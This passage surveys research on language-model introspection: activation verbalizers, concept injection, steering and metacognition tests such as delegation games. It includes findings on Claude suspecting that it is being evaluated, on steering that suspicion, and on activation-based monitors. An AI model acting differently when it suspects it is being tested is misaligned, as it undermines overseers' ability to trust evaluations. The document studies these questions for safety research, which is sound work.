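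Fraser-Taliente's team also edited descriptions and turned them back into activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write a line rhyming with "grab it", the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference between them to Claude's activations. Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

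The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem by using a prompt that asked for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. This shows that the reconstructor can turn a description into a vector with roughly the right effect. The result is less informative about the verbalizer, because the reward formula was already in the prompt.

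The best evidence concerns whether Claude suspects that it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often in safety and ability tests than in ordinary use, even when Claude wrote nothing about it. A person could make the same guess from reading the test questions. But the researchers also added a vector for "being tested" to Claude's activations while keeping the prompts the same. The descriptions then mentioned testing more often in all six evaluations they tried, and less often when they subtracted the vector. The vector may have changed the wording of Claude's replies, so it would have been useful to check whether someone reading those replies could tell the difference.

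### Inventions that help the reconstructor

The autoencoders' descriptions also contain false claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a citation of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

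A made-up detail can persist in the verbalizer's descriptions because it helps the reconstructor. Suppose the verbalizer mentions the same Korean king whenever a passage is about his period. The reconstructor can learn to associate his name with Korean history and recover the activations well, even if none of the passages mentions him. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue on these grounds in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a description is sufficient to identify an activation, not that the description is true.

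Fraser-Taliente's team found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so the verbalizer's wording probably didn't contain a hidden code. Deleting true claims also lowered the score more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy. But neither result rules out cases like the Korean king, since a French translation would still mention him.

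The mathematics of the reconstruction score can also flatter a description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, which audits 1,517 claims from an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, therefore adjusts for chance. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and calculates

adjusted score = (similarity to the right activation − similarity to wrong ones) / (1 − similarity to wrong ones)

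A generic description that fits every activation equally well now scores zero. The adjustment still can't distinguish a true description from a false one that reliably identifies the activation.

The descriptions may also contain less about the particular target than they seem to. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses Anurin's experiments on the autoencoders released for open models. Anurin found that the descriptions mostly summarise the text and include many invented quotations. A reconstructor for one model could use descriptions written for another, although this lost roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. If a description works for both models, much of its content must be information that both models compute from the same text, which Ashuach and colleagues would call public. The loss might reflect private information about the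 target, or habits of wording that one reconstructor had learned and the other hadn't.

### Which results pass the controls

Li's experiments suggest two questions to ask of any verbalizer. Could someone have worked out the answer from the text, and could the verbalizer have known it already? The answers below are inferences from how each test was designed:

| What the verbalizer reported | Could the text supply it? | Could the verbalizer's own knowledge? |
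|---|---|---|
| Currencies, sports and companies (LIT and Patchscopes) | Yes, with general knowledge | Yes |
| The secret word in Taboo (oracle) | No | Only by guessing |
| Shuffled facts about invented people (oracle) | No | Only by guessing |
| The subject of the bad advice (oracle) | No | Only by guessing |
| The invented Oxford study (autoencoder) | No | Yes |
| Suspicion of being tested (autoencoder) | Often | Often |
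| Changes in that suspicion after steering (autoencoder) | Probably not | No |

So some verbalizers do seem to use information that is in the target's activations but not in the prompt. The oracles are the clearest cases, because their parameters came from a model that had never learned the secret. But an oracle that names the right word 21% of the time is still usually wrong, and its wrong answers are worded as confidently as its right ones. The autoencoders avoid one source of error because they receive no question that could suggest an answer, as the insistent question about the shekel did.

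*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) develops tests closer to what an auditor needs. The tests check whether descriptions can reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the target, or show that the target made something up without saying so. Letting the autoencoder use several layers and tokens improved the results, and other changes reduced its false claims. All the scores rose early in training, but some fell with further training. One would expect this if a description can become better at identifying an activation without becoming a better account of it.

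In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from seeking a complete account of how models work to research with nearer safety uses. Models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

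An unreliable description can still be useful if researchers can check it in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente's team noticed that descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led them to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

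## Does a model detect a planted state, or only that something is odd?

Researchers can also plant a state in a model and ask the model about it. Concept injection does this by changing the model's activations but not the text, so the model can't get the answer from the prompt. But the altered state is also unusual, and a model might detect that something is odd without detecting the concept.

### Asking Claude about an injected thought

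Lindsey made most of his vectors from single words. He gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words:

v(bread) = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

He did this for 50 randomly chosen words. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. On injection trials, he multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it at one layer, from the line break before the question to the end of the reply.

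Another Claude model graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, name the right concept, and claim to detect an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The last rule excludes replies in which the model could have based its claim on its own odd wording. In one such reply, Claude denied any injected thought, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then called this strange.

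Lindsey tested nine Claude models. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The models mostly missed weak injections, and very strong ones made them ramble about the concept or write nonsense. Sometimes a model denied the injection while showing its influence, as when it reported no injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". None of the nine models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection.

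A vector might make Claude say "yes" to anything, so Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The injections didn't make Claude say "yes" more often. A vector for bread might also make Claude more likely to talk about bread, and claiming a detection would let it do so. Lindsey therefore told Opus 4.1 that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked. It still detected 18% of the injections.

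The explanation in the prompt mattered more. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that Opus 4.1 had noticed the concept.

Lindsey also tried vectors that didn't represent any known concept. Random vectors had to be much larger before Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100. It detected reversed concept vectors about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. It's unclear what a reversed vector, such as the opposite of "bread", represents, and the model's guesses, which included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", had no apparent pattern. Lindsey suspects that it made them up. If so, Opus 4.1 sometimes detected that he had added something without identifying it.

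### Separating thoughts from text and slips from choices

Injecting the concept "bread" might affect a model as if it had read the word "bread" in its text. To test this, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. At moderate strengths Opus 4.1 could do both, and all nine models were well above chance, so the injection hadn't simply overwritten the sentence. But naming the word is weak evidence of introspection, because a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it introspects.

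In another experiment, Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude's reply as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the "bread" vector while Claude read the sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different concept didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the answer.

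This seems to be the most informative of Lindsey's experiments, because the injection changed Claude's judgment only when the concept matched the word and came before it. Neither a push towards "yes" nor a general sense that something was odd would produce that pattern. The visible text was always the same, so Claude's judgment depended on what its activations had contained before the word appeared. Claude needn't have represented its own intention to do this. It may have a process that checks whether each word fits what came before, and the injection may have made "bread" seem to fit. The best layer for this test was only slightly past the middle of the model, which suggests that Claude doesn't use one general ability for all these tasks.

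Lindsey also told models to think about a topic, such as aquariums, while writing an unrelated sentence. Their activations represented the topic more strongly than when he told them not to think about it, though even with that instruction the representation was often above baseline. This shows that the models have some control over their activations, but a model could follow the instruction without monitoring whether it had succeeded.

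### The same test in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't change Claude's activations, so they have repeated the test on models with public weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. Both detected a moderate share of injections without false alarms under several wordings of the prompt, including one that asked them to be cautious and said injections were rare. When the prompt didn't mention injections, they detected fewer and gave more false alarms.

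Training after the initial stage of predicting text made a large difference. Before this later training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on 42% of trials without one and on about the same share of trials with one. The researchers also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. OLMo first told the two kinds of trial apart after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

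Some training may also hide detections by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. Removing a direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Neither gave a false alarm, in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Their success depended heavily on the layer:

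| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

These percentages leave out garbled and off-topic replies, which Lindsey counted as failures. The right-hand column is more comparable to Claude's 20%, because Lindsey also required the model to identify the right concept. Llama's detection rate was highest at layer 30 and lowest at layer 70, so a researcher who tried only a few concepts at later layers could easily conclude that Llama can't detect injections at all.

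In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by altering its activations while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They stopped the injection before the second exchange, in which they asked whether anyone had injected a concept, so the model could only use what remained in its stored activations. The researchers fixed the text of the first exchange and measured the probability of "yes" directly.

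With a plain question, the injection raised that probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Meaningless filler of the same length helped much less.

Other results suggest that Qwen did not need an accurate explanation. When the question asked only whether some concept seemed especially salient, Qwen did best with the meaningless filler document, answering correctly 84% of the time, averaged over trials with and without an injection. The explanatory document also helped when the question wrongly said that someone had retrained the model's weights. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. The explanation may have changed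 how willing each model was to say "yes" as much as it taught the model where to look.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no sign that eight smaller models, with up to 15 billion parameters, could detect changes to their computation. Ferrara altered various parts of it, including single attention heads, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Given a random pair of trials, one altered and one not, their answers would have identified the altered one 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, when chance is 50%.

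Probes could nevertheless detect the alterations from the activations of two of the models, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident after an alteration. These failures don't contradict the results with much larger models, but they show that a detectable change in a model's activations needn't affect what it reports.

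### A push towards "yes"

Lindsey found no general tendency to say "yes" in Claude, but counting answers can miss one. A more sensitive measure is

L = log P(yes) − log P(no)

which is negative when the model favours "no". In Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), *Detecting the Disturbance*, the model was Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers asked whether it detected an injected thought, L was normally −3.96. A strong injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19. If any rise in L counted as a detection, Llama was right about 97% of the time. But the same injection raised L by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so Llama's apparent ability to detect injections was only a general push towards "yes".

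The same increase in L can change a model's answer to one question and not another. If L starts at −2, an increase of 3.2 raises the probability of "yes" from 12% to 77%. If L starts at −10, the same increase raises it from 0.005% to 0.11%, and the model still almost always answers "no". A vector could therefore make a model say it has an injected thought without making it say that people can breathe underwater, even if the vector raised L equally for both questions.

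An injection might also make the model less certain of everything, so that it spreads its probabilities more evenly across answers (higher entropy). This would make "yes" more likely where the model would otherwise confidently answer "no", but less likely where it would confidently answer "yes". Researchers can therefore distinguish this effect from a push towards "yes" by including questions whose answer is yes.

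Pearson-Vogel's team did so and found almost no change on obvious questions of either kind. But they compared probabilities, which barely move when a model starts out nearly certain. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" shifted by up to 26 percentage points, and with some prompts it shifted more than it did on the question about injection. Reduced certainty could therefore explain part of their result.

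Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B control questions similar to the one about injected thoughts, including whether someone had injected a thought into another model, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection in the other model as often as in itself. At one of the better settings, it said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies and answered "yes" about the cow in 16%. It reported an injected thought of its own more often than either, so the push towards "yes" explains much of the effect but not all.

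*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives another reason to doubt that a push towards "yes" is the whole explanation. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, and for each pair they injected the difference between the two concept vectors, then the opposite of that difference. In 23% of the pairs, both injections led Gemma to report a thought. A single "yes" direction can't fully explain this, because a vector and its opposite shouldn't both push the model towards "yes". The result doesn't rule out reduced certainty, since a disturbance in either direction could make a model less sure.

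### Finding the altered sentence

A push towards "yes" or reduced certainty wouldn't help a model locate an injection. Hahami's team gave Llama ten sentences, added a vector while it processed one of them, and asked which one. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers injected a vector into two sentences at different strengths, Llama picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. They swapped the strengths on half the trials, so a preference for one position couldn't explain the result. Llama lost both abilities when the researchers injected the vector after roughly the first ten layers.

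So even a fairly small model can use information about a change in its activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how hard that information is to find. They added a vector to OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector. They then trained a probe to identify the sentence from the activations at the point where the model would give its answer.

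| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model was only guessing, although a simple classifier could have identified the answer. Even on a network with random weights, a probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% when the labels were shuffled. A large disturbance evidently leaves a trace in later activations whether or not the network can monitor itself. To find the sentence, a model only needs to learn to use that trace. The base model's success also shows that this task differs from Lindsey's, since the related OLMo-3.1 couldn't distinguish altered from unaltered trials in a yes-or-no test until after preference training.

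### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

A model that has noticed an injected thought may name the concept correctly without recognising it. Injecting the vector for "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread", so once it begins to say what the thought is about, it could produce the right word for that reason alone. Lindsey also considers the naming less surprising than the detection. Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection doesn't depend on the concept at all, and their best evidence comes from wrong guesses about what the concept is.

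When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. It also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21%. Both models' wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected words. If the models had partly recognised the concepts, one would expect more near misses, such as "flour" for "bread". Instead, they seem to have detected that something was unusual and defaulted to a typical word.

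Wrong guesses can't show how the models produced the right ones, because a model might recognise some concepts fully and others not at all, and say "apple" only when recognition fails. Lederman and Mahowald therefore tried to change detection and naming separately. The model usually acknowledges the instructions with "Ok", but they replaced this with the word they were about to inject, such as "Bread". In Qwen, correct naming rose by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11. In Llama, the increases were up to 9 and 8 points. Qwen named the right concept much less often when they stopped the injection before it began its reply. These results suggest that detection and naming depend on at least partly different processes.

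They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may sense that something has affected them and then invent an explanation. It also resembles the simplest kind of memory monitoring that Hampton considered, a signal only that a memory is present. Such a signal would still be private. A model that detects an injected thought without recognising the concept may therefore have privileged access, but to much less than its description of the thought suggests.

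Other evidence suggests that the model retains some information about the concept. Pearson-Vogel's team gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected earlier. They read its choice from a layer near the output because the signal weakened in the final layers. With the best prompt, it correctly identified "programming" almost every time, "death" 89% of the time and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread".

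The researchers summarised the results as mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reveals about the injected concept. The maximum for nine equally likely concepts is

log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

and the best prompt reached 1.66 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that the earlier injection may have made the concept more likely in any later answer, so Qwen could choose it without recognising it as something injected. Lindsey's experiment with prefilled words faces less of a problem here, because Claude didn't have to name the concept. It had to judge whether a word was its own, and its judgment changed only when the injected concept matched the word. Even if detecting an injection doesn't require recognising the concept, some other reports about a model's earlier states seem to depend on content.

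### A thought planted by the prompt

On every injection trial in Lindsey's main experiment, the experimenter had altered Claude's activations and Claude's state was unusual, so a correct "yes" doesn't show which of the two Claude had detected. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but began the prompt with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about apples".

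They first allowed the models to answer only that someone had injected a thought or that nobody had. The table gives the share of trials on which three of the models claimed an injection:

| Model | Nothing changed | Vector injected | Misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma claimed an injection more than four times as often after the misleading prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections with few false alarms, as Claude had, but also wrongly claimed injections after misleading prompts. Qwen2.5 72B almost never claimed an injection.

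These mistakes are partly excusable. A model told to obsess about apples does have an unusual state that someone else planted, and "nothing" was the only other answer it could give. Singh's team therefore added a third option, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. Gemma and both Llama models still failed to separate the two interventions reliably, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

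| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the misleading prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, Llama was about as likely to blame the prompt as to report an injected thought, as expected if it had detected only that something was odd. Its answers still carried some information, because it reported an injected thought more than twice as often after a real injection as after the misleading prompt. That may be only because the real injection was the larger disturbance.

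The bottom row is also hard to interpret as a failure of introspection. Anyone reading the prompt could have identified the misleading instructions, yet Llama answered "nothing" on more than half of those trials. It may have failed to classify the instructions as manipulation, or to connect the question with the text above it. Because Llama often failed the easy, visible part of the task, it is a poor subject for testing whether a model can recognise the hidden part.

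The layer where the concept is injected may also matter. Singh's team chose the settings at which each model detected injections most accurately, and for Llama 3.1 70B that was layer 2 of 80. A change that early passes through nearly all the processing the model applies to words, so it may be particularly hard to distinguish from a change in the text. Claude did best when Lindsey injected the concept two-thirds of the way through, and it could still repeat the text it was reading when the injection was made there. Nobody outside Anthropic can give Claude the misleading prompts and the injections together, so Singh's results don't show that Claude would confuse them.

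Another, more basic reply, which Singh and colleagues accept, is that a system can genuinely monitor its own states without identifying their source. You can notice that you feel anxious without knowing whether the cause is an exam or too much coffee. Similarly, a model might correctly represent that it is preoccupied with apples without representing whether a prompt or a vector caused this. Distinguishing the two causes would not prove that the model monitors itself either, because a first-order process could learn the typical signature of an injected vector.

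Singh's test therefore can't show whether these models introspect. But it undermines the more specific claim that their reports track interventions on their activations, because the models often make the same report when nobody has intervened. To show that it detects injected thoughts, a model would have to distinguish them from thoughts that came from the prompt.

### Models trained to detect injections

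Training can make detection much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time and gave no false alarms. Two of the seven models detected half of the injections or fewer.

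Success with new concepts shows that the models didn't just memorise the training examples, but it doesn't show a general ability to observe themselves, because the researchers made all the vectors in the same way. When they made vectors for the same concepts by other methods, Gemma 2 9B detected most of those that pointed in similar directions to the training vectors. It detected about 90% of those from one kind of probe, but only 1% of those from principal components. Rivera and Africa conclude that it had learned to detect certain directions, not anomalies in general.

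This training therefore makes detection weaker evidence of introspection. A model that detects injections without being trained to do so must be using an ability it developed for another purpose, which might include monitoring its own states. A trained model could have learned a detector specific to the test. Ferrara fine-tuned a model that correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials, and used it to check that the test could register success. Critics of the dolphin study raised a similar objection about the animal's training on particular tones.

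The trained models also did not use their detections to resist the injections. Rivera and Africa asked factual questions while injecting vectors that favoured a particular wrong answer. Averaged over several injection strengths, the original Gemma 2 9B gave that answer 14% of the time and the trained version 40%. This was partly because strong injections often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones remained fluent and gave the wrong answer.

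## Do tests that use choices instead of words avoid the problem?

Ackerman tested language models by their choices, as researchers do with animals. When a model has to act on its confidence, imitating how people describe their confidence doesn't help it.

### Two games based on animal research

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate try to get as many questions right as possible between them. The model first sees a record of 50 earlier questions, which shows its own answers, but not whether they were right, and which questions the teammate got right, but not the teammate's answers. For each new question, the model either answers or passes the question to the teammate. If it can tell which questions it would get wrong, it should pass those.

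Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, using difficult science questions and obscure factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Every model first answered all the questions without the option to delegate. This baseline serves the same purpose as the forced tests in Hampton's experiment with monkeys.

The main measure was the correlation between getting a question right at baseline and choosing to answer it in the game, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty. The highest value for any model on any question set was 0.3, so baseline success accounted for at most 9% of the remaining variation in the choices. This is a strict test, because a model could base its choices on its confidence and still score badly if that confidence were misleading. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's baseline answer, which measures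 how widely the model spread its probabilities over the options. For the best model, the correlation between entropy and the choice was nearly 0.5.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a baseline question again, but not the answer it gave. A message tells it, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. In a control version, the message says only that the answer was lost. If the model changes a fraction c of its answers in the game and c₀ in the control, its score is

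(c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

A model that changes 60% in the game and 20% in the control scores 0.5, about the same as the best models.

Ackerman checked whether the models were choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to their choices. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. But a model could succeed by lowering its score for whichever option looks best, without working out what it said before. This might explain why models changed their answers more often when they had been less certain, since a small reduction changes the top choice only if the second choice is close. An outsider that found the same option attractive could do this too.

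Ackerman calls the abilities limited because the effects are small and few models showed them on every question set. In the Delegate Game, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than its better member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another. Some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. When models answered a question themselves, their answer differed from their baseline answer nearly 30% of the time, so their confidence had probably changed too. Newer models generally did better, and models released since August 2025 may do better still.

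### What removing the words changes

Ackerman also asked the models in words how confident they were. In most cases, these ratings followed visible signs of difficulty more closely than the delegation choices did, and followed baseline entropy less closely. So using choices instead of words seems to help.

A researcher who counts only choices can ignore the model's explanations for them. When the prompt left room for explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its choice by citing a score that nobody had given it. In one explanation it claimed to have got 32 of the 50 earlier questions right, and in another it claimed to have got 32 wrong.

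The kind of choice matters as well. In a simpler game, models could answer a question, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, or pass. Compared with the Delegate Game, their choices more closely followed their estimates of how many educated people would know the answer. Blandfort and Pawar asked models about their habits both directly and by making them choose between pairs of options. The paired choices helped only where direct questions had led the models to deny a behaviour.

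Choices can also hide an ability. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), models could keep or withdraw their answers. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of both their right and their wrong answers. The benchmark classes this as monitoring without control, but the choices would look the same if the models weren't monitoring at all. The capuchins raised the same difficulty, because they began to decline tests only when guessing became riskier.

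### The cues that remain

Hampton's environmental cues are easy to find in a written question, because its topic, length and apparent obscurity are all visible. Several of the models Ackerman tested delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Ackerman's analysis controlled for topic, answer type, human ratings of difficulty, length and the share of non-letter characters. For models whose probabilities were available, it also controlled for the model's estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. These cues were often as good at predicting the models' choices as baseline entropy or correctness.

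No list of this kind can include every cue, and questions that are hard for people aren't always hard for language models. A better control would be to train a second model on the first one's successes and failures, then have it predict which questions the first should delegate. Ackerman didn't include this control. The second model might do well, since Xiao found that Qwen could predict Llama's successes as well as Llama could. Even a crude predictor can do well on some tests. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examined a set of answerable and unanswerable questions used to test whether models abstain appropriately. A classifier that counted words ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 87% of the time.

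The reasoning a model writes before it chooses is the closest equivalent to a behavioural cue such as hesitation. If a model writes three different answers and then delegates, anyone reading the text could have predicted the choice. Ackerman's main control was to have most models choose without writing any reasoning. For models that do reason in writing, the missing control is to give another model the same reasoning and see whether it makes the same choices.

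Response competition applies almost literally to the multiple-choice version, where the model's next token is either the letter of an answer or the letter for delegating, whichever scores highest. If the letter for delegating always has the same modest score, the model delegates whenever every answer scores lower, as in the strength model that Smith and colleagues proposed for animals.

Ackerman addressed this with a version in which the model first outputs only its choice to answer or delegate, and is shown the question again if it chooses to answer. The models he tested this way still generally succeeded, though the effect was smaller. Because the question came before the choice, this version is closer to Templer's experiment with the order of images than to Hampton's, in which the monkeys chose before the test appeared. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent of Hampton's experiment, such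 as asking for the choice before the answer options appear.

### Does confidence drive the choice?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to show that confidence causes models to abstain. GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then was given them again with abstaining as a fifth option. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its original answer, adjusted to match its accuracy. This predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's average difficulty, how easily a search found relevant text, or features of the question's wording. They didn't test the most informative alternative, which is another model's confidence in the same question.

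GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Hampton's comparison of forced and chosen tests implies that it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right if its answers had stayed the same. It used its confidence to decide which questions to skip, but its confidence was a poor predictor of which answers would be wrong.

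The researchers then changed Gemma 3 27B's activations. They took 25 trials in which it had given its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and 25 in which the gap was small, and used the difference in average activations between the two sets as a confidence vector. Without intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Subtracting the vector at full strength raised the rate to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%.

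The text was the same throughout, so visible cues can't explain this large effect. But the researchers had built the vector partly from the probability of abstaining, so it could just as well represent a tendency not to abstain as confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how Gemma used its confidence. They measured the shift as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Since Gemma abstains when that option is the most probable, this measure is nearly the same thing as the choice it is supposed to explain.

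A later experiment avoids the competition between answering and abstaining. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence before telling them that a choice would follow. The models then received their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Their ratings predicted these choices better than they predicted whether the answers were right.

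For the four models that didn't reason in writing, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the answer's probability could predict. The remainder typically scored 0.64 at predicting the model's decision and 0.49 at predicting correctness, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer scored 0.94 at predicting the model's upcoming decision and 0.66 at predicting correctness. Adding a vector specific to stated confidence also shifted Gemma's decisions.

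These results suggest that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer. That readiness could still be a response to how the question looks, though the result held when Kumaran controlled for each question's difficulty. The other four models did reason in writing, and they had that text available both when they rated their confidence and when they decided, so they could have based both on it.

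### Measuring sensitivity instead of accuracy

A model that is usually right can seem to know itself well by always claiming to know. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so saying "yes" every time would have matched its performance 92.7% of the time. Its actual claims matched 90.7% of the time. Park's team therefore used a version of d′ that compares how often the model says it knows when its answer is right with how often it says so when its answer is wrong. Always saying "yes" doesn't help on this measure, because it raises both rates. Gemini scored 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95.

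Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, also adjusted for how well models do the underlying task. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium each did three two-choice tasks, such as judging whether "the" had been deleted from a sentence. Their metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so their confidence ratings used much of the information behind their answers. The ratio can't show whether that information was private.

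The same researchers told the models that a mistake in one direction would be especially serious. The models usually became more reluctant to give the risky answer, and GPT-5 did so in every task. This is a sensible response to risk, but a model that shifted towards the safer answer by a fixed amount would respond the same way without estimating its uncertainty.

Meta-d′ needs a task with two possible answers, so it doesn't suit open questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, instead measured how much a model's average token probability reveals about whether its answer is right:

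information the probability gives about correctness / total uncertainty about correctness

Four small models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions. An earlier version of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. That ranking came largely from a scoring program that missed correct answers inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The corrected figures also measure only the information in the models' probabilities, because the models had no chance to act on those probabilities.

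The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes the sensitivity and efficiency found in such studies as generally weak to moderate.

### Training a model to know what it knows

Park's team also trained models to judge their knowledge better. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each on its answers and its claims to know, and moved the original's parameters towards the best copies. Qwen2.5 3B's sensitivity rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The improvement carried over to a task it hadn't practised, choosing whether to answer a question or say "I don't know". Its choices matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%.

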